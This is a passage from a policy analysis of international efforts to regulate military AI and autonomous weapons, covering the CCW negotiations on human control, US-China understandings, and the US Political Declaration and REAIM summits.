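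Chinese specialists make a similar case. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at a research centre in Beijing, describes AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma in which neither country will pause alone. Li hopes for a system of risk warnings and incident reports, and for red lines around the most dangerous conduct. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. If so, rejecting a weak arrangement would leave the two countries without one.

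War on the Rocks in fact shares the opposing view that none of this constrains anything. It says the dialogue and the channel have no enforcement or verification, would not slow either country's AI development and are not arms control. Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. The later Shenzhen understanding does not change this assessment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

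Both judgements can be right because they concern different things. The incident channel could be useful without limiting any weapons, provided that the right people answer it and the two sides agree on a threshold. The Shenzhen understanding is supposed to be a limit, so it should be judged by whether it changes what either armed force does, and so far there is no sign that it has. Early in 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", and Bessent told CNBC that the understanding would not affect the two countries' competition. The understanding may still help officers or diplomats who want to argue for human approval, because they can now cite two presidents. Their opponents can also cite the presidents, because an operation launched by one person and then run by software would satisfy Bessent's last version of the rule.

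## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade in Geneva trying to specify what human control of a weapon requires. In September 2026 they agreed, with the United States, Russia and China all accepting, on a text far more detailed than any statement by the US and Chinese leaders. The text is not binding, and negotiators cut several of its firmest clauses in the last days of negotiation. In November the same governments agreed to work for two more years on an instrument that may or may not become law.

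### A forum that needs everyone's consent

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in separate protocols, such as the 1995 one on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so a single party can block a new protocol. Supporters of the forum accept the consensus rule because a treaty written elsewhere might leave out the countries that build autonomous weapons. Singapore's delegation argued in September 2026 that binding rules without those countries would hardly be effective, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting.

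The parties first took up the subject in 2013 and created a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, international humanitarian law (the law on how states may fight) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles are less demanding about control, referring to "human-machine interaction" that may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could arguably satisfy that by testing the software thoroughly before delivery and letting it run without human involvement afterwards.

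In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The mandate was an example of constructive ambiguity, because governments could treat the elements as draft treaty articles or as notes for a voluntary code, depending on whether they wanted a treaty. The group met for 30 days over the three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft known as the rolling text.

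### Which weapons the text covers

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

The chair dropped the word "identify" from the draft in May 2025 and restored it in December. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the word as one of the most debated issues of the September session. Adding this third function can narrow the category of weapons covered. If a weapon counts only when it performs all three tasks, a government can escape the rules by giving a person a brief part in one of them. To limit this problem, the December draft added a clause that keeps a weapon covered even if a person sets "the parameters of the target(s)". *GGE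 Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers thought the clause inadequate.

Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, thinks the list of verbs is the wrong approach. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that armed forces spread identification and selection over many stages. People carry out some of these stages even for a fully autonomous weapon, such as choosing a type of target and deciding how close a match the software needs. Sari would return to "select and engage" and read "select" as including identification. This definition would probably be harder to evade, but the group kept all three verbs.

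States had a similar argument over the word "lethal". In December the chair removed a definition of it and relied instead on another clause, which keeps a weapon covered even if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. The United Nations transcript of the debate in the final week shows that South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. Panama objected that humanitarian law has no concept of lethality and also protects people from injury and civilian property from damage.

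Delegations also had to distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary guided ones. A missile that steers itself toward a tank chosen by the crew that fired it should not count as autonomous, so the text excludes weapons used against a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", chosen by people. Ireland considered this exclusion a loophole, because the operator's original judgement about the target becomes less valid the longer a weapon searches. Brazil wanted to tie the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had chosen each target in the group. The existing wording might allow software to choose individual targets within a broad category.

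### What human judgement and control would require

The central phrase of the December draft is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is a successor to "meaningful human control", which campaigners and many governments prefer but the United States has long resisted. The draft treats this judgement and control as necessary for using autonomous weapons lawfully and lists measures that states should take to secure it:

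- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with "assessment of legal obligations by a human".
- Make sure that users can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning.
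- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

This list is specific enough for an engineer or a commander to use, unlike "humans should always be involved". But it contains no figures for area, hours or number of targets, and it uses "should" rather than "must". The term "context-appropriate" also allows the amount of control to vary. That is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it lets each government decide how much control its own circumstances require.

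The draft would not have covered much of the AI that armies use most. If software recommends a building as a target and an officer approves the strike, a person has selected the target, so the system falls outside the draft's characterisation of autonomous weapons, however little time the officer had. If the published account is right, the draft would not have applied to a strike like the one on the school in Minab.

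Lawyers disagree about what a human must assess. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari argues that this duty concerns the particular object under attack. A person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle a sensor has just found is one. When a weapon picks its own target, only the weapon can make that check. If the draft reserved every legal assessment for a person, no autonomous weapon could comply, and the rules on how to use them would have no purpose. Sari therefore reads the clause as requiring a person to be responsible for the assessment but not to perform all of it.

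The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the opposite view, that people cannot delegate such determinations to machines. It holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, and that this person must be satisfied at that moment that every strike that may follow will be lawful. Sari shows that this is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own insistence on checking targets up to the last moment. The ICRC's position is more convincing for very restricted uses. Someone who sends a weapon against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea for half an hour may know enough in advance, which is why the ICRC wants strict limits on area, time and target type.

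### What changed before adoption

The chair, In den Bosch, circulated a revised report on 3 September 2026, with a day and a half of talks left. The revision dropped a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to that day's UN transcript, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted it.

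Larger cuts followed on the last day. US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. Each delegation brought about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. The group adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, but stopped the clock so that the official date would be 4 September.

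| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered weapons | Systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | A "working characterization" based on what a system "is capable of", with an exclusion for specific targets or groups that people have determined |
| Human involvement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
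| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | No clear prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" where a system cannot be used lawfully | Deleted |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard required | Deleted |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| System changes its own mission parameters | Only with human intervention, if the change is significant | Limits missing, according to France |

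Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final version refers only to humanitarian law, while the earlier text referred to all international law. The final version therefore leaves out human rights law, which matters when police or border guards use a weapon outside a war.

Critics also regretted the loss of four words, "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable". Brazil told a meeting the following week that every earlier version of the text had included predictability, reliability and traceability. The December draft omitted them, however, and observers complained in January. By June, the draft required a weapon's critical functions to meet all four standards. Compared with the December draft, the adopted report therefore lost less on this point than the complaints suggest, though the four standards were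 among the few that a laboratory could have tested.

The Post also reported that the two delegations had removed a requirement for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The closest provision in the December draft concerned human assessment of legal obligations, and Sari reads it as never having required a person to approve each target.

The report became firmer in at least one place. The December draft recommended that states "should" review new weapons for legality, and Türkiye's comments on the near-final text show that this had become "must". But the United States said afterwards that the group had not agreed on when states should review a system that they later modify, which is a serious gap for weapons whose software changes every few weeks.

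The new word order in "control and human judgement" could also matter because "human" now modifies only "judgement". A government could therefore argue that technical limits built into the weapon provide the control. Italy said that people exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", which would fit that argument. Other delegations, including France and Peru, continued to refer to human control.

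### Readings recorded on the day of adoption

On the afternoon of 4 September, before the final round of bargaining, in den Bosch, the chair, put the group's understanding of the characterisation on record. According to the United Nations transcript, which was generated by speech-recognition software, the chair explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so a system's intended purpose or main function makes no difference. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. If the software chooses targets from a category, such as tanks in general, the weapon is covered.

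This explanation closes much of the loophole that worried Ireland. No delegation disputed it when the chair asked for comments, so it comes close to an agreed statement, although it interprets a report and not a treaty. Colombia later asked that future work build on the chair's explanation as well as the text, presumably because the report does not include the explanation.

Türkiye was the only delegation to take the floor. It had prepared a statement for the moment of adoption but read it out early because there would be no opportunity later. The statement made joining the consensus conditional on several understandings:

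- The elements create no new legal obligations.
- Wherever the text uses "must", it refers only to obligations that a state already has. Türkiye is not a party to the 1977 protocol and does not accept that the text reflects customary law binding on everyone.
- References to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.
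- The group's work should not serve as a step toward a legally binding instrument.

Türkiye asked for the statement to go into the record, and the chair agreed. Because the statement is unilateral, it does not bind the other 127 parties, but it largely determines what Türkiye has accepted. On this reading, a government that thinks existing law already permits a weapon has no reason to change how it uses the weapon. If the elements become a protocol, lawyers could consult the statement as part of the negotiating record.

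Türkiye also said it read a paragraph on mission parameters as still allowing a weapon to act alone within limits that a person had approved beforehand. France later listed limits on changing those parameters among the elements missing from the report, so Türkiye may have qualified a rule that negotiators deleted a few hours later.

Other governments gave their interpretations the next week, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference. Russia said that each state should decide the "specific forms and methods" of human control for itself, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. This goes further than Türkiye's statement because it makes control a matter of national choice. Panama took almost the opposite position, saying that nobody may interpret the elements in a way that conflicts with existing law, including the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks and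 the duty to hold violators accountable. The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as a critical advance. It can easily apply them because a 2023 Pentagon directive already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update of that directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September.

### One loitering munition, two definitions

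The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. Its crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. As Sari describes it, the Harpy searches for radar signals, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. It breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

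A crew might send a Harpy to search enemy territory where several radars are operating. The Harpy combines a weapon with sensors and software, as the December characterisation requires. It identifies a radar by matching its signal to a library. It also selects the target, because the crew does not know which radar it will attack, and then engages without asking anyone. People compiled the library and chose the search area, but neither setting such parameters nor having equipment as its target excludes a weapon from the characterisation. The Harpy is therefore an autonomous weapon under the draft.

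Under the December draft, the crew could still legally use the Harpy if they could anticipate and limit its effects. The Harpy recognises radar signals but cannot detect what is next to the antenna, so the crew would need good reason to think that there were no civilians near any radar in the area. They would also need to limit how long it searches, and either be able to deactivate it or rely on a self-destruct mechanism.

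Now suppose that the crew has already located the four radars of one air-defence battery and launches the Harpy against them. The four radars look like a "specific group of targets", which the adopted report excludes. But under the chair's explanation, classification depends on what a weapon can do, and the Harpy can still find radars that nobody has located. The United States has long classified weapons by how people use them. Its statement to the group, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous when fired at a tank that the operator has identified, but can count as autonomous when sent to loiter and find a tank by itself. The United States could therefore treat this launch as outside the text, while another government, relying on the chair's explanation, treated it as inside. Brazil's point about time also applies,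 because if the battery drives away after two hours and another radar takes its place, the Harpy may attack a target that the crew never chose.

China's criteria give a very different result. In a 2022 working paper for the group, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and listed five characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill. The Harpy does.
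2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task. This is arguably true once the Harpy is in the air, though a person launched it and chose the area.
3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A version with a command to abort would not meet this criterion.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets. The Harpy attacks only signals that match its library.
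5. **Evolution:** the weapon learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. The Harpy's library does not change in flight.

The Harpy fails at least the fourth and fifth criteria, so it is not an unacceptable weapon if all five must apply. According to the paper, such weapons "should include" these characteristics, which suggests that all five are required, though the wording is not conclusive. If they are, a manufacturer could make almost any weapon acceptable by adding an off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately, so China could support a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it is likely to build. China joined the consensus on the broader characterisation in September 2026, but the report covers weapons in order to regulate them, and joining did not commit China to treat any more of them as unacceptable.

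### The argument over "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase caught on quickly because it expressed a concern that most people share without requiring them to agree on specific machines, distances or time limits. Governments that wanted a ban could support it, as could governments that wanted to keep most of their weapons. Later phrases have served the same purpose. All 128 parties accepted that control and human judgement are necessary, which they would surely not have done if the text had specified how much.

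In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof accepts that an imprecise standard has benefits for a technology that is still changing. But she warns that a vague new standard could weaken the older and clearer rules of humanitarian law. An army might argue, for example, that a strike was acceptable because a person had meaningful control of the weapon, even though nobody took feasible precautions to spare civilians. Crootof proposes an interpretive floor, under which states may still disagree about what the phrase requires but may not interpret it as permitting less protection than existing law provides.

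In its September 2026 statement, Panama in effect treated existing law as the minimum that control and judgement require. Türkiye denied that they require anything more. If a government accepted both positions, the phrase would add nothing to existing law, which is perhaps the best argument for the critics who call the term empty. Sari makes a milder criticism, writing that abstractions of this kind frame the problem but give little guidance in concrete cases.

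Other critics think the phrase does harm. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems, which armed forces have automated for decades. They found that operators often had neither the time nor the understanding to question the system's output. In 2003, for example, an American Patriot battery in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado jet after its system classified the aircraft as a missile. Governments still describe such systems as under human control. Bode and Watts argue that this practice has set a low standard for acceptable control without any public debate. If they are right, a treaty that requires "appropriate" control might allow weapons that its supporters hoped to forbid, because existing practice would define "appropriate".

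Sari nevertheless advised the group to leave the concept open if it could not agree on details, since a shallow definition could steer governments' later work in the wrong direction. Austria feared that leaving it open would lead to "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Sari's advice depends on governments doing the later work. India and the United States both proposed that states exchange information about how they apply the rules, which might gradually narrow the differences. But these exchanges would be voluntary, so a government with something to hide could decline to share information.

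### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the elements. By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate a treaty, including a majority of the CCW parties (70 of 128). About 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon, according to Reuters figures in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

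Support was wider still at the UN General Assembly in New York, which has adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes that resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. But voting for a nonbinding resolution commits a government to little, which probably explains part of the difference between the 163 votes in New York and the 76 declarations in Geneva.

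Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), asked for a one-year mandate. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding negotiations. According to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a report by The Guardian, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction from the first day but said the Americans were looking for a consensus. In September the United States had already said that any further work would almost certainly need several years.

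According to the Guardian, China and Iran were among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. China's five criteria help explain its openness, because a protocol that banned only the weapons they describe would require it to give up little. The Guardian lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a nonbinding agreement. France may have been more flexible than that, since it had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate.

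The United States told the conference that Trump and Xi had talked that week about the need for human control of autonomous weapons. This is the second time the United States has said that the Shenzhen talks covered military matters, and China has not confirmed either account. The United States still did not accept a binding treaty.

Early on Saturday 21 November the parties reached a compromise. The group of experts has two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument and will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Under the 2023 mandate, the group had to produce only "elements of an instrument". The parties kept the consensus rule and postponed the question of legal force, which that mandate had left open.

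Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", as did the conference's Swiss president. In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Nakamitsu acknowledges that the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026, but says that the path to one "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated that states should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Both descriptions of the mandate are accurate. The optimistic one depends on every opponent of a binding treaty, including Russia and the United States, dropping their opposition by late 2028, and neither country has given any sign of doing so. A nonbinding instrument is considerably more likely, since it is the only kind that the main opponents have not ruled out.

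The treaty's supporters could also leave the CCW and negotiate where no state has a veto, as governments did for cluster munitions. A General Assembly process could start with a majority vote. South Africa, which also wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September against moving the talks, because only the CCW brings together states with such different military capabilities. Outside the CCW, supporters could write the clear prohibitions they lost in September, but the United States and Russia probably would not sign.

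## The US Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also written texts on military AI that no single state can veto, because each government decides for itself whether to endorse them. The United States drafted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Three others came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. These texts cover all military AI, including the targeting software that the UN text leaves out, and none is legally binding.

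### From twelve measures to ten

The US State Department unveiled the Declaration on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. A legal note, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), traces the Declaration's twelve "best practices" to earlier Pentagon and NATO principles. When the note appeared eight months later, no other government had publicly endorsed them. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine work on a treaty.

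The United States then revised the text with other governments. On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the new version, which Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reproduce with a commentary. Under its ten measures, states should:

- **A:** have their armed forces adopt and implement the principles
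- **B:** take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure lawful use
- **C:** have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems
- **D:** take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias
- **E:** ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care
- **F:** use data and design methods that their own defence personnel can understand and audit
- **G:** train users to know a system's limits and to resist automation bias
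- **H:** give each system explicit, well-defined uses
- **I:** test systems for those uses throughout their life cycles
- **J:** put safeguards in place, such as the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves

The Political Declaration defines its terms broadly. Artificial intelligence "may be understood" as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and autonomy as a spectrum that involves a system operating without further human intervention after activation. "Military AI capabilities" include weapons, intelligence analysis, and payroll systems.

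*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) describes the changes between the two versions, most of which were small. "Deliberate steps" against bias became "proactive steps", which replaced the Pentagon's adjective with NATO's. Negotiators added the reference to automation bias and required design methods to be transparent to defence personnel as well as auditable. They also widened the legal baseline: the opening paragraph of the February version mentioned only humanitarian law (U.S. Department of State, 2023), while the November version requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law. In the UN talks three years later, negotiators narrowed the legal baseline.

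The wording on human judgement became weaker between the February and November versions. The February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). The closest November measure, E, requires only "appropriate care". Measure G mentions "context-informed judgments", but only as the purpose of training users.

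The biggest loss was a passage in the February version that asked every endorsing state to adopt the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Depp reports that many of the non-nuclear states Washington was courting objected, because they thought that agreeing to rules for nuclear weapons would make the weapons seem legitimate. Negotiators removed the passage, the only one aimed at nuclear-armed states, to win over the states that objected.

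The closing commitments in the November text still include a promise to keep discussing implementation, although Depp also says the new version abandoned it. The drafters seem to have moved it out of the numbered list. That change and the removal of the nuclear passage account for the drop from twelve measures to ten.

### Who judges compliance

Several measures depend on words that each government interprets for itself. Suppose that an army uses software to rank buildings as targets.

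| Measure | Wording, with the open words in bold | What the army could do and still claim to comply |
|---|---|---|
| B | "take **appropriate steps**, **such as** legal reviews" | Train its officers in the law of war and skip the legal review |
| E | "**relevant** personnel exercise **appropriate** care" | Hold the officer who approves a strike to a standard of care, but not the staff who keep the building data up to date |
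| J | "**appropriate** safeguards to **mitigate** risks of failures" | Provide an off switch, but no warning when the data are old |

If the published account of the Minab strike is right, old data of this kind led to the attack on the school.

Steene, a Pentagon official who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks defend its qualifiers. They argue that the Declaration uses "relevant" because different people build, deploy and use a system, and "minimize" because no army could eliminate unintended bias altogether. "Appropriate," they say, allows stronger safeguards where a failure could cause more harm. These are fair points, since the Declaration applies to both payroll software and missiles. Any fixed standard would be too strict for one or too lax for the other, so some vagueness was almost unavoidable.

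The larger weakness is that nobody outside a government can check its judgement. Steene and Jenks explain that measure F does not require states to allow outside audits. Endorsing states also promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they implement the measures, but each state decides what is appropriate.

Measure H, which calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", is firmer. A general-purpose chatbot, like the one that reportedly misidentified a merchant ship's cargo in 2026, hardly has such uses. An army that let analysts rely on one without first defining its use would arguably breach the measure.

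### Three summits and their endorsements

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | 58 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 63 | Yes | No | Not invited |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No | No |

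The summit in The Hague brought together about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). The governments that endorsed the call to action promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to develop national strategies. The legal note gives their number as 57, but the Dutch foreign minister told the closing session that there were already more than 60 (Hoekstra, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023). China endorsed the text but recommended working through the UN (Reuters, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*). Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse it.

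In Seoul, 63 states adopted the Blueprint, a list of 20 actions. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, India and Israel attended but declined to adopt it, and that the hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Blueprint restored an idea the United States had cut from its Declaration, human control of all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, China objected mainly to this provision. Two months later, China accepted a narrower sentence on nuclear decisions in a bilateral statement with the United States, so it was evidently willing to endorse the general principle.

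The third text, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), was supposed to turn principles into practice. It recommends audit trails, incident reporting, testing against defined uses, and a national official responsible for the subject. Software that supports decisions "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and the amount of human involvement should take account of factors such as training and fatigue. This covers the officer who approves a target in 20 seconds, though the text sets no minimum time. Many recommendations have escape clauses. States should "consider" risk assessments and should share information about oversight "where consistent with national security". The text does not mention nuclear weapons.

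### Why fewer governments signed at A Coruña

Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 endorsed the text on 5 February 2026. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, counted 40 three weeks later, and the undated list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. If all 45 attended, slightly more than half of the countries present have now endorsed the text, compared with roughly 63% in Seoul. Some of the initial shortfall may be because governments needed more time, but the share is still lower than in Seoul, and the United States, which endorsed the Seoul text, has not endorsed this one.

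In The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". Two rival armies might both be safer if both tested their AI thoroughly before using it. But an army that tests while its rival doesn't will field its systems later, so each has a reason to test less. This explains why states avoid limits that could put them at a disadvantage. It explains less convincingly why they refused this text, which lets them share only what they like and merely "consider" risk assessments. The dilemma also existed in 2024, when 63 states signed.

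Relations with Washington had changed since then. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe made countries hesitant to sign joint texts, and RSIS mentions fears in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. The American specialists Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose. Both superpowers sent much smaller delegations than they had to Seoul.

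Another explanation is that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even nonbinding ones, according to Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process.

The list of endorsers gives some support to both explanations. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland rely heavily on American protection against Russia, and none of them endorsed the Pathways text. Yet a few months earlier all four had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against, so deference to Washington can't be the whole explanation unless the Greenland dispute changed their minds. The resolution only arranged further discussion, whereas the Pathways text recommends particular practices, so their support for the first but not the second fits Afina's account. But Finland and Romania, which are just as exposed to Russia, endorsed the Pathways text.

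RSIS rejects the idea that the UN process drew support away from the summits, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions too. It also points to the delay of the third summit, which the organisers had planned for 2025. By the time it met, some of the momentum had gone.

The United States and China did not sign in A Coruña. The US government had by then turned against international rules on military AI in general. China's delegation said that weapons must always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role, but its published statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, does not explain why China didn't sign. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, suggested that China declined because the principles were vague, they would entrench Western technological dominance, and no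 one could verify compliance. Jin also wrote that China needed to avoid being constrained while it caught up, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the text lacked binding force.

### What the texts have changed

The states that endorsed the Declaration worked together on it for about a year. In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries at the first plenary meeting, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsing states set up three working groups, one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation, and one on legal reviews, senior oversight and bias. The United States led the groups with Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal, and officials planned a second conference for 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal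 to co-lead global push* (2024). The groups let officials from dozens of armed forces exchange practices, but there is no public record that they produced a technical standard.

The summits have a clearer diplomatic legacy. The Hague meeting led to a Global Commission of experts, which published its recommendations in September 2025. The Pathways text adopted two of the commission's five core recommendations and left out the other three: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear use, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where 159 states supported their first resolution in 2024. That resolution led to a report by the secretary-general. A second scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer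 and Boulanin, 2026) notes that only 31 states sent views for the report, compared with 73 for a similar one on autonomous weapons, which suggests many governments do not yet have a developed position on the broader subject.

There is no evidence that any government has cancelled a system, rewritten a procurement rule or changed its testing because of the Declaration or the summits. The best-documented practices predate both, and the Declaration mostly extended existing US rules to other countries. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles in 2020 and a plan for applying them in 2022. It updated its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, a month before the Declaration appeared. Steene and Jenks cite that directive as an example of senior officials overseeing a high-consequence system.

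Such exports could still matter to a country that was starting without rules. Showing an effect would require finding an endorsing state that introduced, say, a testing requirement after 2023 and linked it to the Declaration. The promise to publish information about implementation could have produced that evidence if endorsing states had agreed on a format and a deadline.

### The Declaration under the Trump administration

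The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security. A government can abandon a political declaration by stopping work on it, without giving notice or a reason. The United States, the declaration's main sponsor, appears to have done this, though the text still exists.

US policy has also moved away from the Declaration. The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and allows "any lawful use" of AI. That standard is compatible with measure B, on legality, but would not by itself require the training, bias checks and lifelong testing in the other measures, much of which goes beyond clear legal requirements. American practice may have changed less than the rhetoric, because the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons remained in force while the Pentagon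 revised it.

In late 2025 the United States voted against the UN resolution on military AI, after supporting the previous one. The United States warned of an "unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". The resolution passed in December by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also opposed.

### Norms among the willing

Supporters of these texts hope that armed forces that agree on testing and training will have fewer accidents, and that other armies will gradually come to see the same practices as normal. They mostly do not expect the texts to restrain a hostile power directly. Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that REAIM could take over the training and advice that the Declaration used to provide. A government has a selfish reason to follow many of the measures, since badly tested software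 can kill its own troops whatever its rivals do. Allies have another reason, because a country may refuse to work alongside foreign autonomous systems it considers unsafe, as Depp points out.

For measures like these, the prisoner's dilemma is weaker than Brekelmans suggested, and a coalition can benefit even without Russia or China. This argument does not extend to measures that give up a military advantage, such as slowing target approval to give officers time to think, because the behaviour of rivals matters there and Russia and China are outside the coalition.

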